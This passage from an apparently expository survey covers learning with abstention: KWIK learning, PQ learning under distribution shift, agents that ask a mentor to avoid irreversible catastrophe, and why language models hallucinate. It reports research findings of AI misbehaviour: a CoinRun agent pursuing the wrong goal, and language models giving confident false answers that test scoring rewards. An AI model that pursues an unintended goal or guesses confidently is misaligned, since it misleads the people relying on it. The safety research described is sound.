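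The enumeration algorithm reaches the limit of 1,023 abstentions when each question separates one hypothesis from the rest. If every question divided the surviving hypotheses evenly, it would also abstain only 10 times. But questions that separate just one hypothesis arise in ordinary classes, such as conjunctions (rules like "A and C and F"). With n yes-or-no variables, a learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while the number of abstentions a KWIK learner may need grows like 2^(n/2). For 40 variables, that is 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

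An infinite class can be easier to learn than a large finite one. Suppose the learner must predict the distance from any place on a map to an unknown point. Each true distance it sees places the point on a circle. Two circles usually leave two possible positions, and a third distance, measured from a place not in line with the first two, determines which is correct. Li and colleagues show that three abstentions are always enough.

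### Estimating a coin's bias

When observations are noisy, one of them is no longer enough to eliminate a hypothesis. Suppose the learner has to state a coin's probability of heads to within ε, and each "I don't know" lets it see one toss. By the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, the share of heads in T tosses is wrong by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Tε²). This is no more than δ if

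T ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence, T must be at least ln(40)/0.02, which is about 184.4. The learner therefore abstains 185 times and then answers every later question about this coin. An accuracy of 0.05 would require 738 abstentions.

If the coin is fair, the learner answers about 0.5, and this counts as knowledge. KWIK therefore distinguishes a fair coin from an unfamiliar one, unlike the 80% rule for board positions.

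The numbers rise quickly in larger problems. To learn 100 separate coins with the same overall confidence, the learner can allow each coin a hundredth of the 5% risk, which requires 415 tosses per coin, or 41,500 in total. For weighted sums of d features, like the road costs, d abstentions are enough without noise. With noise, Li and colleagues report a bound of about d³/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 features and an accuracy of ε = 0.1, that is 10 million abstentions, compared with 10 without noise.

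### Allowing a few mistakes

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) relaxes the rule against mistakes by allowing the learner up to k of them. Within that limit, the learner tries to abstain as little as possible. It sees the correct answer after every step, whether or not it abstained.

Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. For each question, it counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict yes and how many predict no. If the smaller group has fewer than 32 members, the square root of 1,024, the learner gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains. Each abstention removes at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be at most 32 abstentions before the first mistake. After a mistake, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain, and the enumeration algorithm can finish with at most 32 more abstentions, for a total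 of at most 64.

Sayedi and colleagues generalise this to (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1)) abstentions for k mistakes.

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum abstentions with 1,024 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 |

Allowing a first mistake saves far more abstentions than allowing any later one. Sayedi and colleagues reduce the 64 to about 45 by adjusting the threshold as hypotheses disappear. They compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg you have to go up one floor at a time, but with two you can skip floors until the first one breaks.

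Counting hypotheses takes too long when a class is very large, so Sayedi and colleagues also give faster methods for particular classes. Suppose a dish makes a patient ill if it contains at least one of an unknown set of harmful ingredients, out of 20 ingredients in total. The learner says "ill" if the dish contains an ingredient known to be harmful, and "well" if all its ingredients are known to be safe. Otherwise, if the dish has exactly one ingredient of unknown status, the learner abstains, and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If it has two or more, the learner says "ill", and if this is wrong, all of them are safe. Each abstention therefore determines the status of one ingredient and each mistake determines the status of at least two, so a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most 20 − 2M times. The standard method without abstention can make 20 mistakes. Demaine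 and Zadimoghaddam (2014), in *Learning Disjunctions*, later developed a near-optimal tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions for rules of this kind.

These savings depend on the learner seeing the correct answer after it gives its own. Under the original KWIK rules, a learner that wrongly says "no" to the code that opens the lock gets no feedback, so it can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

### Test inputs from any source

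Sometimes nobody can supply the correct answer when the learner abstains. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that looks for abnormalities in lung scans and was trained before COVID-19 existed. It has to classify a batch of new, unlabeled scans, some of which are unlike anything in its training data.

In their framework, called PQ learning, the learner receives labelled training examples from a source P and unlabelled test inputs from a source Q. Q can be anything, but the true rule must be the same for both sources. The learner outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and the system abstains on all other inputs. The guarantee bounds two rates:

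- the error rate on Q, which is the probability that the system answers a test input and is wrong
- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that the system abstains on a new input of the training type.

No useful bound on the abstention rate on Q is possible in general, because a system should abstain on everything if Q is completely unlike P. The abstention rate on Q is at most the abstention rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

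The unlabelled test inputs are essential. Suppose the true rule says "yes" inside some interval of the number line and "no" outside it, and all the training examples are "no". The interval may lie in a gap between two neighbouring training inputs, and the training data do not show which one. Abstaining in every gap would reject nearly all future inputs. But if the learner can see the test inputs, it can abstain only in gaps that contain more than, say, 10 of them, and answer "no" elsewhere. The interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most 10 errors on the test inputs.

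Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes. It trains a classifier h, then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs. If h were still wrong on more than that share, the true rule would be such a rule, and the search would have continued. Unlike the enumeration algorithm, which abstains on every disagreement between surviving hypotheses, Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few of the actual test inputs.

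The guarantee needs a lot of data. For intervals, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and 95% confidence, the theorem bounds the error rate at 26% and the rejection rate at 13%. With a million of each, the bounds are 3.1% and 1.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can shrink the sum of the two rates faster than one over the square root of the number of training examples. In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error can shrink in proportion to one over the number of examples.

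The error rate is also a share of all test inputs, not just the ones the system answers. If the system answers 10% of the test inputs and the error rate is 5%, half of its answers are wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of this approach on images of handwritten letters, using classifiers trained on eight lowercase letters. In one test, half of the images were ordinary letters and half were near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. SelectiveNet, an existing network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 76.8%. Nothing in its training data indicated that the test would repeat its mistakes thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish training images from test images, and abstained on those that looked like test images. With a suitable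 threshold, this kept both the error rate and the rejection rate low. In another test, capital letters replaced the near-copies, and SelectiveNet's error rate was only 0.8%.

The framework puts no limit on abstentions for groups that are rare in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using it when designers could collect more representative data. Their example is photo-based gender classifiers, which are much less accurate on dark-skinned faces.

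### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these guarantees assume that the true rule, or one close to it, belongs to the class. Suppose a smaller bar has three customers, Ann, Bob and Cal. The learner again assumes that one customer starts fights and another prevents them, which leaves six hypotheses. In fact Ann and Bob both start fights, and Cal prevents them.

On the first evening, Ann is alone in the bar. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner abstains and then learns that there was a fight. Only the two hypotheses in which Ann starts fights remain. On the second evening, Bob is alone. Both hypotheses predict peace, so the learner says "no fight" and is wrong. It gets no feedback after answering, so it will make the same mistake whenever Bob is alone. The bound on abstentions still holds, but the learner has stopped abstaining because it eliminated the alternatives, even though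 it hasn't found the truth. Li and colleagues list learning without this assumption as an open problem.

PQ learning can tolerate some misfit, but with much weaker guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 1% of inputs from each source, no algorithm can guarantee both an error rate on Q and a rejection rate on P below √(0.01/8), or about 3.5%.

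Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give what they describe as the sharpest known bound on the error rate in this situation. Apart from a small term that shrinks with more data, it is

test error of the best rule + (training error of the best rule + lowest training error in the class)/(allowed rejection rate).

The best rule here is the one with the lowest combined error on both sources. If each of the three errors is 1%, the bound is 21% when the allowed rejection rate is 10%, and 11% when it is 20%. A designer would probably consider a classifier that is wrong on 1% of familiar inputs a good fit, but that error rate is still too high for a strong guarantee on arbitrary inputs.

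### Finding the answer in a reasonable time

Rejectron also relies on finding the rule in a class that makes the fewest errors on given data, which can take a computer impractically long even for simple classes. Researchers have therefore studied a seemingly easier task called testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner may reject the whole test set but not individual inputs.

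Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that this task is no easier when the training inputs can come from any source. They show how to convert a learner that accepts or rejects whole test sets into one that judges individual inputs. If the first learner accepts, its classifier can be used everywhere. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the training and test inputs, and the method uses that difference to divide the inputs into regions. It continues until each region meets one of three conditions:

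- The learner accepts the region, so the system uses its classifier there.
- Nearly all inputs in the region are test inputs, so the system abstains.
- Nearly all inputs in the region are training inputs, so any answer will do, because few test inputs fall there.

As a result, both tasks are as hard as a problem that researchers have long believed to be intractable. This is true even for halfspaces, which are rules that separate inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Klivans and colleagues avoid this by letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. It can then learn halfspaces efficiently, with no assumptions about either source. They contrast this with a 2025 result that such questions do not help in a related task with the same training and test source.

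Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead assume that the training inputs follow a known, regular distribution, while the test inputs can still be anything. Their algorithm first learns a classifier, then finds groups of inputs that are much more common in the test data than in the training data, taking the classifier's answers into account, and abstains on them. Each step removes far more test inputs than training inputs, so the algorithm rarely abstains on inputs from P. For long rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", it is much faster than earlier methods.

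*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to agents that learn by copying demonstrations (imitation learning) and whose environment may later respond differently to their actions.

### Predicting human judgements

jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, discusses these methods for a system that predicts how a person would answer yes-or-no questions. The concern is with settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic and new questions may not resemble the training data. The system should predict the person's answer when it can do so reliably, and otherwise ask the person and learn from the answer.

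*Reliable prediction* describes a KWIK learner with 100 experts, which are programs that each give a probability for the person's answer. At least one of them is good. If the experts that have done well so far give probabilities within ε of each other, the system outputs one of these. If their probabilities differ by more than that, for example if one gives 0.20 and the rest give about 0.90, the system gets the person's answer and uses it to score the experts.

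Since the experts give probabilities, one answer rarely shows which of them is wrong. For two competing predictors, Li and colleagues add up the squared errors on the questions where the predictions differ clearly, and trust the predictor with the lower total. With an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their bound implies that a reliable comparison may need up to about 3,300 such questions. *Reliable prediction* also notes that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or weighted sums of features. The set of rules a neural network can represent is far more complicated than either.

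A Bayesian version can handle more hypotheses by giving each one a prior weight. Suppose every hypothesis gives a definite yes or no, and the true one has a prior weight of at least w. The learner answers only if the hypotheses that disagree with its answer have less than a share w of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis always has at least that share, so it can't be one of them, and the answer is right. Each abstention removes at least a share w of the remaining weight, so the learner abstains at most ln(w)/ln(1 − w) times. If w is 0.1, that is at most 21 times, even with infinitely many hypotheses. The designer has to know a low enough value of w, which is a weighted form of the assumption that the truth is in the class.

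This method requires access to the separate hypotheses. *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* poses an open problem in which the designer can see only the predictor's combined output. The system answers 100,000 questions a day, and a person has time to answer one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is poor, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible. *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers a predictor that gives equal weight to the intended hypothesis and to one that differs from it only on a few strategically chosen questions. Human feedback on one of these questions would eliminate the wrong hypothesis, but the designer has to find such a question first.

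A forecast of 50% is not enough to identify the question on which the predictor's hypotheses give opposite answers, because the predictor also gives 50% when the person is equally likely to say yes or no. Suppose the day's questions include 10,000 of that second kind and only one of the first. If the designer picks one of the 50% forecasts at random, the chance of picking the right question is about 1 in 10,000.

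Pair prediction could help in principle. After seeing one answer, the predictor would keep its forecast for a second, independent answer at 50% on the undecided questions but move it to nearly 100% on the disputed one. However, the method's guarantees hold only on average over familiar inputs, so they could fail on a few strategically chosen questions.

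## Agents that ask a mentor when a mistake could be irreversible

A KWIK learner sees the right answer after it says "I don't know", but the framework does not specify who makes the decision in the meantime. An agent that drives a car or operates on a patient has to do something at every step. Such an agent can abstain by handing the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted program. The outcome is then as good as the mentor's choice. The agent still has to decide when to ask, and it cannot try a dangerous action to find out what happens.

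### Why learning by trial and error fails

Theorists usually judge an agent that learns while acting by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than a reference policy. The standard guarantee is that average regret per step goes to zero. An agent can meet this standard while its total number of mistakes keeps growing, as long as mistakes become rarer. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million steps, so its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an error nobody can repair, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving the shorter run and a 0.004% chance of surviving the longer one.

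Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. From the starting state, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and neither can be undone. An agent that learns only from its own actions cannot tell the two actions apart until it has chosen, so no method of learning this way can guarantee a high reward.

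Most earlier guarantees rule out this problem by assumption. Some theorists assume the agent is reset periodically, and others assume it can get from any state to any other. A third group compares the agent with the reference policy only in the states the agent reaches. By this measure, an agent in Hell does as well as the reference policy, because every action there earns 0.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

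Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change the objective. At each step, the agent observes an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, in which case it sees and takes the mentor's action. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

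μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps. A payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps has an average of 0.999 but a product of only 0.37.

The agent never sees these payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices. Plaut, Zhu and Russell define regret as the expected difference between the logarithm of the mentor's product and the logarithm of the agent's. They require total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero as T grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks must also go to zero.

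The agent could not learn anything about new inputs if the mentor's advice applied only to the exact input it asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume local generalization. If the mentor chooses action a at input x and action a′ at input x′, then

|μ(x, a) − μ(x, a′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where L is a constant. With L = 0.5, using advice from an input 0.1 away changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.05.

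Whether local generalization holds depends on how the designer measures distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be the wrong measure of similarity. Without local generalization, a single wrong action could be fatal even on an input that looked familiar, and no algorithm could succeed in general, even if the mentor's policy were simple.

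### When the agent has to keep asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent with local generalization alone either asks the mentor for help on a constant share of steps or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

In the proof, the inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and an adversary divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so advice about one section doesn't help in the next. The dangerous action has a payoff of 1 at the edges of its section and is worst in the middle, where local generalization limits the danger to L/2 divided by the number of sections.

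Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 times over a million steps, divided into 10,000 sections. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. It chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−11), or less than 1 in 50,000.

The adversary has to choose the number of sections carefully. With a million sections, the dangerous actions would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving. With only 100 sections, the agent would have enough questions to ask in every one. In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

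### Asking only about unfamiliar inputs

An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use two standard simplicity conditions from ordinary online learning, which assumes that no mistake is catastrophic. Either condition is enough for both the agent's regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help to go to zero.

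- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the learner sees the right action after each guess.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions.

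For example, suppose a delivery robot measures how slippery the ground is from 0 to 1, and the mentor drives below some threshold and stops above it. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it stops at the lower of two inputs and drives at the higher one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary who could choose inputs with unlimited precision could keep placing them near the unknown threshold.

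The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a test for unfamiliar inputs. At each step, it does the following:

1. The ordinary method proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored input at which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is more than a limit ε, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action and stores the input with that action.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

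It also sometimes asks at random, so that the ordinary method can learn which rules fit the mentor. Suppose the mentor's threshold is 0.62 and ε is 0.10. The table leaves out the random questions.

| Input | Proposed action | Nearest stored input with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Drive | None | Asks, and the mentor drives |
| 0.25 | Drive | 0.20 (0.05 away) | Drives |
| 0.70 | Drive | 0.20 (0.50 away) | Asks, and the mentor stops |
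| 0.28 | Stop | 0.70 (0.42 away) | Asks, and the mentor drives |
| 0.55 | Drive | 0.28 (0.27 away) | Asks, and the mentor drives |
| 0.63 | Drive | 0.55 (0.08 away) | Drives |

At 0.28, the agent asks the mentor even though the stored input 0.20 is only 0.08 away, because the mentor drove at 0.20 and so that input doesn't support stopping. At 0.63, the agent makes a mistake, because the mentor would have stopped. But the agent relied on advice about an input only 0.08 away, so with L = 0.5 the mistake lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.04.

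The ordinary method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits how bad each one can be. In the 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues generalise the proof so that the distance test works with any suitable ordinary method. The table below applies their bounds to the threshold rules, with L = 1 and constant factors ignored.

| Steps | Questions | Mistakes | Maximum cost per mistake | Maximum total cost |
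|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 69 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 100 million | 1 million (1%) | 1,400 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |

The agent makes more mistakes in the longer run, but they do less total harm because the designer sets a smaller ε for that run. If ε were fixed, the total harm would grow with the number of mistakes.

These figures assume that each input is a single number. If each input consists of n numbers, the number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), because the agent needs stored advice throughout an n-dimensional space. With 10 numbers per input, the agent would ask about 43 million times in 100 million steps, again ignoring constants. The share of steps on which it asks would take about 10²² steps to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent an initial set of recorded decisions, so that it does not have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

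### Earning reward when some steps cannot be undone

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish very little. The 2026 paper therefore extends the guarantee to reward in Markov decision processes where the agent cannot return from some states. Plaut and colleagues compare the total reward of the agent and the mentor when each starts from the same state and follows its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, because regret includes the reward lost later as a result of an early error.

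Local generalization now has to apply to transitions between states. If two states are close, taking the mentor's action from one in the other must lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. A wrong action in a familiar state is then unlikely to put the agent on a different path from the mentor's. If it does, the agent loses at most the reward from the remaining steps.

The same algorithm works unchanged. If its total loss over T steps of the catastrophe problem is at most R, its regret in the new problem is at most (T + 1) × R, provided rewards also satisfy local generalization. For example, if R is 0.02 over 10,000 steps, the agent earns at most about 200 less reward than the mentor, out of a possible 10,000. Since R goes to zero as T grows, so does the average regret per step. Plaut and colleagues also prove a version that does not need local generalization for rewards.

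As far as the researchers know, this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible steps and infinitely many states. Two earlier methods from 2019 allowed irreversible steps but assumed a finite number of states, and their regret bounds grew in proportion to that number.

The algorithm never uses observed rewards, so it cannot learn that an action is better than the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the algorithm is only guaranteed to perform close to the mentor's level.

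### Planning for the worst while a mentor is available

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reward-based agent that combines a worst-case estimate, as in pessimistic reinforcement learning, with the option of deferring to a mentor. The agent starts with a list of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far. It gives each model a probability, which it updates as it learns.

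To choose a plan, the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a level β. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives it, then picks the plan with the highest score.

| World model | Probability | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 0 | 0 |

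An agent that averages over all three models prefers A, which averages about 0.75, to B, which averages about 0.57. With β = 95%, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and prefers B, because B's worst case is 0.5 and A's is 0.2.

Before acting, the agent also estimates whether the mentor would do better. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.7 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the gap is 0.2, and the agent defers 10% of the time when the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2.

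The agent always defers to the mentor if its best worst-case value is 0. With β = 98%, it would have to include the third model, in which both plans are worth 0, so it would let the mentor decide.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models. They prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of asking goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails at random, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee compares the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached, so it would still hold if an irreversible mistake had left both with only low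 rewards available.

A separate theorem covers safety. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true world model. The constant c relates w to the initial probability of a second model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can make the second model less probable relative to the true one. So if β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model in its set, and any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

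The designers do not need to describe E or even think of it in advance, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's class of models to represent. But the agent is equally reluctant to cause a harmless or beneficial event before the mentor has.

The required β can be very close to 100%. If w and c are both 1%, for example, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.9999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which should raise the probability of the true model. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020) under the same title, adds that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting. He was unsure how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust.

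Nobody could run this agent with a realistic class of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by considering every possible sequence of events up to a planning horizon. With two actions, ten observations, two rewards and a 10% reduction per step in the weight of future rewards, the agent must look 44 steps ahead and consider about 10⁷⁰ sequences to calculate values to within 0.01. It must also update its probabilities for a potentially infinite list of models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm avoids this by measuring distances to stored inputs, although it can still be slow if the class of policies is large.

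### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

All these guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. If the mentor has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps is only 37%, and an agent that matches it perfectly does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent for that task.

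Cohen and Hutter warn that a person monitoring an agent may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even though that person would never carry it out. In both designs, the mentor therefore chooses the action instead of approving the agent's proposal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy. A tired doctor who gives different answers to the same question would violate this assumption. Cohen and Hutter's agent, however, can model a mentor whose choices are partly random.

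The theory assumes that the mentor answers immediately, but a person may need time to respond and may be supervising many agents at once. In the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes that an agent should do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. Doing nothing is safe for a robot about to pick up a cup, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

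The agenda also describes work by Liaw and Plaut (2026) on agents without a mentor. At each step, the agent either commits to a policy it learned in training or abstains by using a safe fallback. If it abstains, it gets a reward of 0 and doesn't learn what reward it would have got by committing. The agent knows how far each state is from a familiar reference point, where committing has a positive reward. The reward for committing cannot change abruptly with distance. If that reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, for example, committing at a distance of 0.2 cannot lose more than 0.2.

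The agent therefore explores only states close to the reference point and stops committing in regions where it has enough evidence that the reward is negative. The designer can let the agent explore a larger area if it has more steps in which to benefit from what it learns. Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per step goes to zero if the states are independent draws from a single distribution. This guarantee allows small losses from exploration, so it does not prevent a catastrophe that begins at a sharp boundary.

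### Detecting unfamiliar situations in practice

The distance test assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Experiments in the agenda show how difficult this can be. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to jump over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. The training data fit two goals equally well: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the wall.

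Trinh and colleagues (2024) and Czempin and colleagues (2026) let the agent ask for help. In the later version, a mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. The researchers compared the average reward of different methods for deciding when to ask, at different rates of asking, and used random requests at the start of a level as a baseline.

The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asks the mentor for help when its most probable action has a probability below some threshold. In the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation. More sophisticated methods, including one that uses an ensemble of networks and one designed to detect unusual inputs, did not beat this random baseline. Plaut suspects that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect.

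The fixed-probability method works because a confused agent spends longer in a level. An agent that asks with 1% probability at each step has a 39% chance of asking at least once in a level that takes 50 steps, and a 99% chance in one that takes 500. The method is useful in CoinRun, where running to the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, it would often die before asking. Plaut describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best.

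A language model's probabilities can also help predict when it is wrong. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five multiple-choice datasets. Chat models' probabilities for their chosen answers were poorly calibrated but usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model always gives right answers a probability of 0.9 and wrong answers 0.8. A threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly, although neither number matches how often those answers are right. More capable models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers better, but in chat models calibration did not improve with capability.

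Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that use tools would abandon risky tasks when given permission. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with three prompts, and another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A short prompt with permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. A detailed prompt with instructions to quit if, for example, the model could not rule out negative consequences raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

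The average safety gain was larger for the proprietary Gemini, Claude and GPT models, at 0.64. But the experiment had no comparison prompt that asked for safe behaviour without mentioning quitting. As Plaut acknowledges, the improvement may therefore come from the reminder about safety rather than the option to quit.

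## Test scores that penalise wrong answers from language models

A language model that lacks the information to answer a question often gives a specific, confident and false answer instead of abstaining, which researchers call a hallucination. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology offered an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a date only if the model knew it, and got three different dates, all wrong.

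"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that training on text leads a model to produce false statements even if the text contains none, and that the usual tests then reward the model for guessing. The paper proposes that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question.

### From judging statements to producing them

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to give high probability to the text that people wrote. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. In their judging task, half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this task by accepting a statement when its own probability for that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. If V is the number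 of valid statements, then

generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, and the model has never seen the answer. One date is true and 364 are false, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the model rejects every date. Half the judging task uses the true date and half uses false ones, so its judging error rate is 50%. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

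A model that always writes "I don't know" never states a false date, and the theorem allows for this through δ. This model accepts only "I don't know", which it gives 100% of the time. If the training text always states a date, "I don't know" makes up 0% of it, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

However, pretraining pushes δ towards 0. If a model assigns 60% of its probability to the statements it accepts, but those statements make up 70% of the text, raising their probabilities lowers the training loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore has no such gap at a minimum of the loss. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

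A finished product can avoid hallucinations despite the theorem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of the text that people write.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

No pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so a model can't learn birthdays the way it learns spelling. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text.

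The singleton rate is the chance that a training example, removed at random, states a fact that appears nowhere in the remaining text. It therefore estimates how often new text will involve a fact the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model gives specific answers about as often as the text does, so it has to guess when a fact is unseen.

For birthdays, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99% the error rate is at least

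singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons and δ is 0, the error rate is at least 18%. With only a million examples, the same singleton rate guarantees just 8%. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most the singleton rate plus 13/√N, so for large N no better bound is possible. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship.

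The singleton rate does not explain every hallucination. Models often invent academic references, although most real references appear in several places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause here, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their simplest example of a poor model is a program that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the program treats them alike and is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

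### Tests that reward a guess

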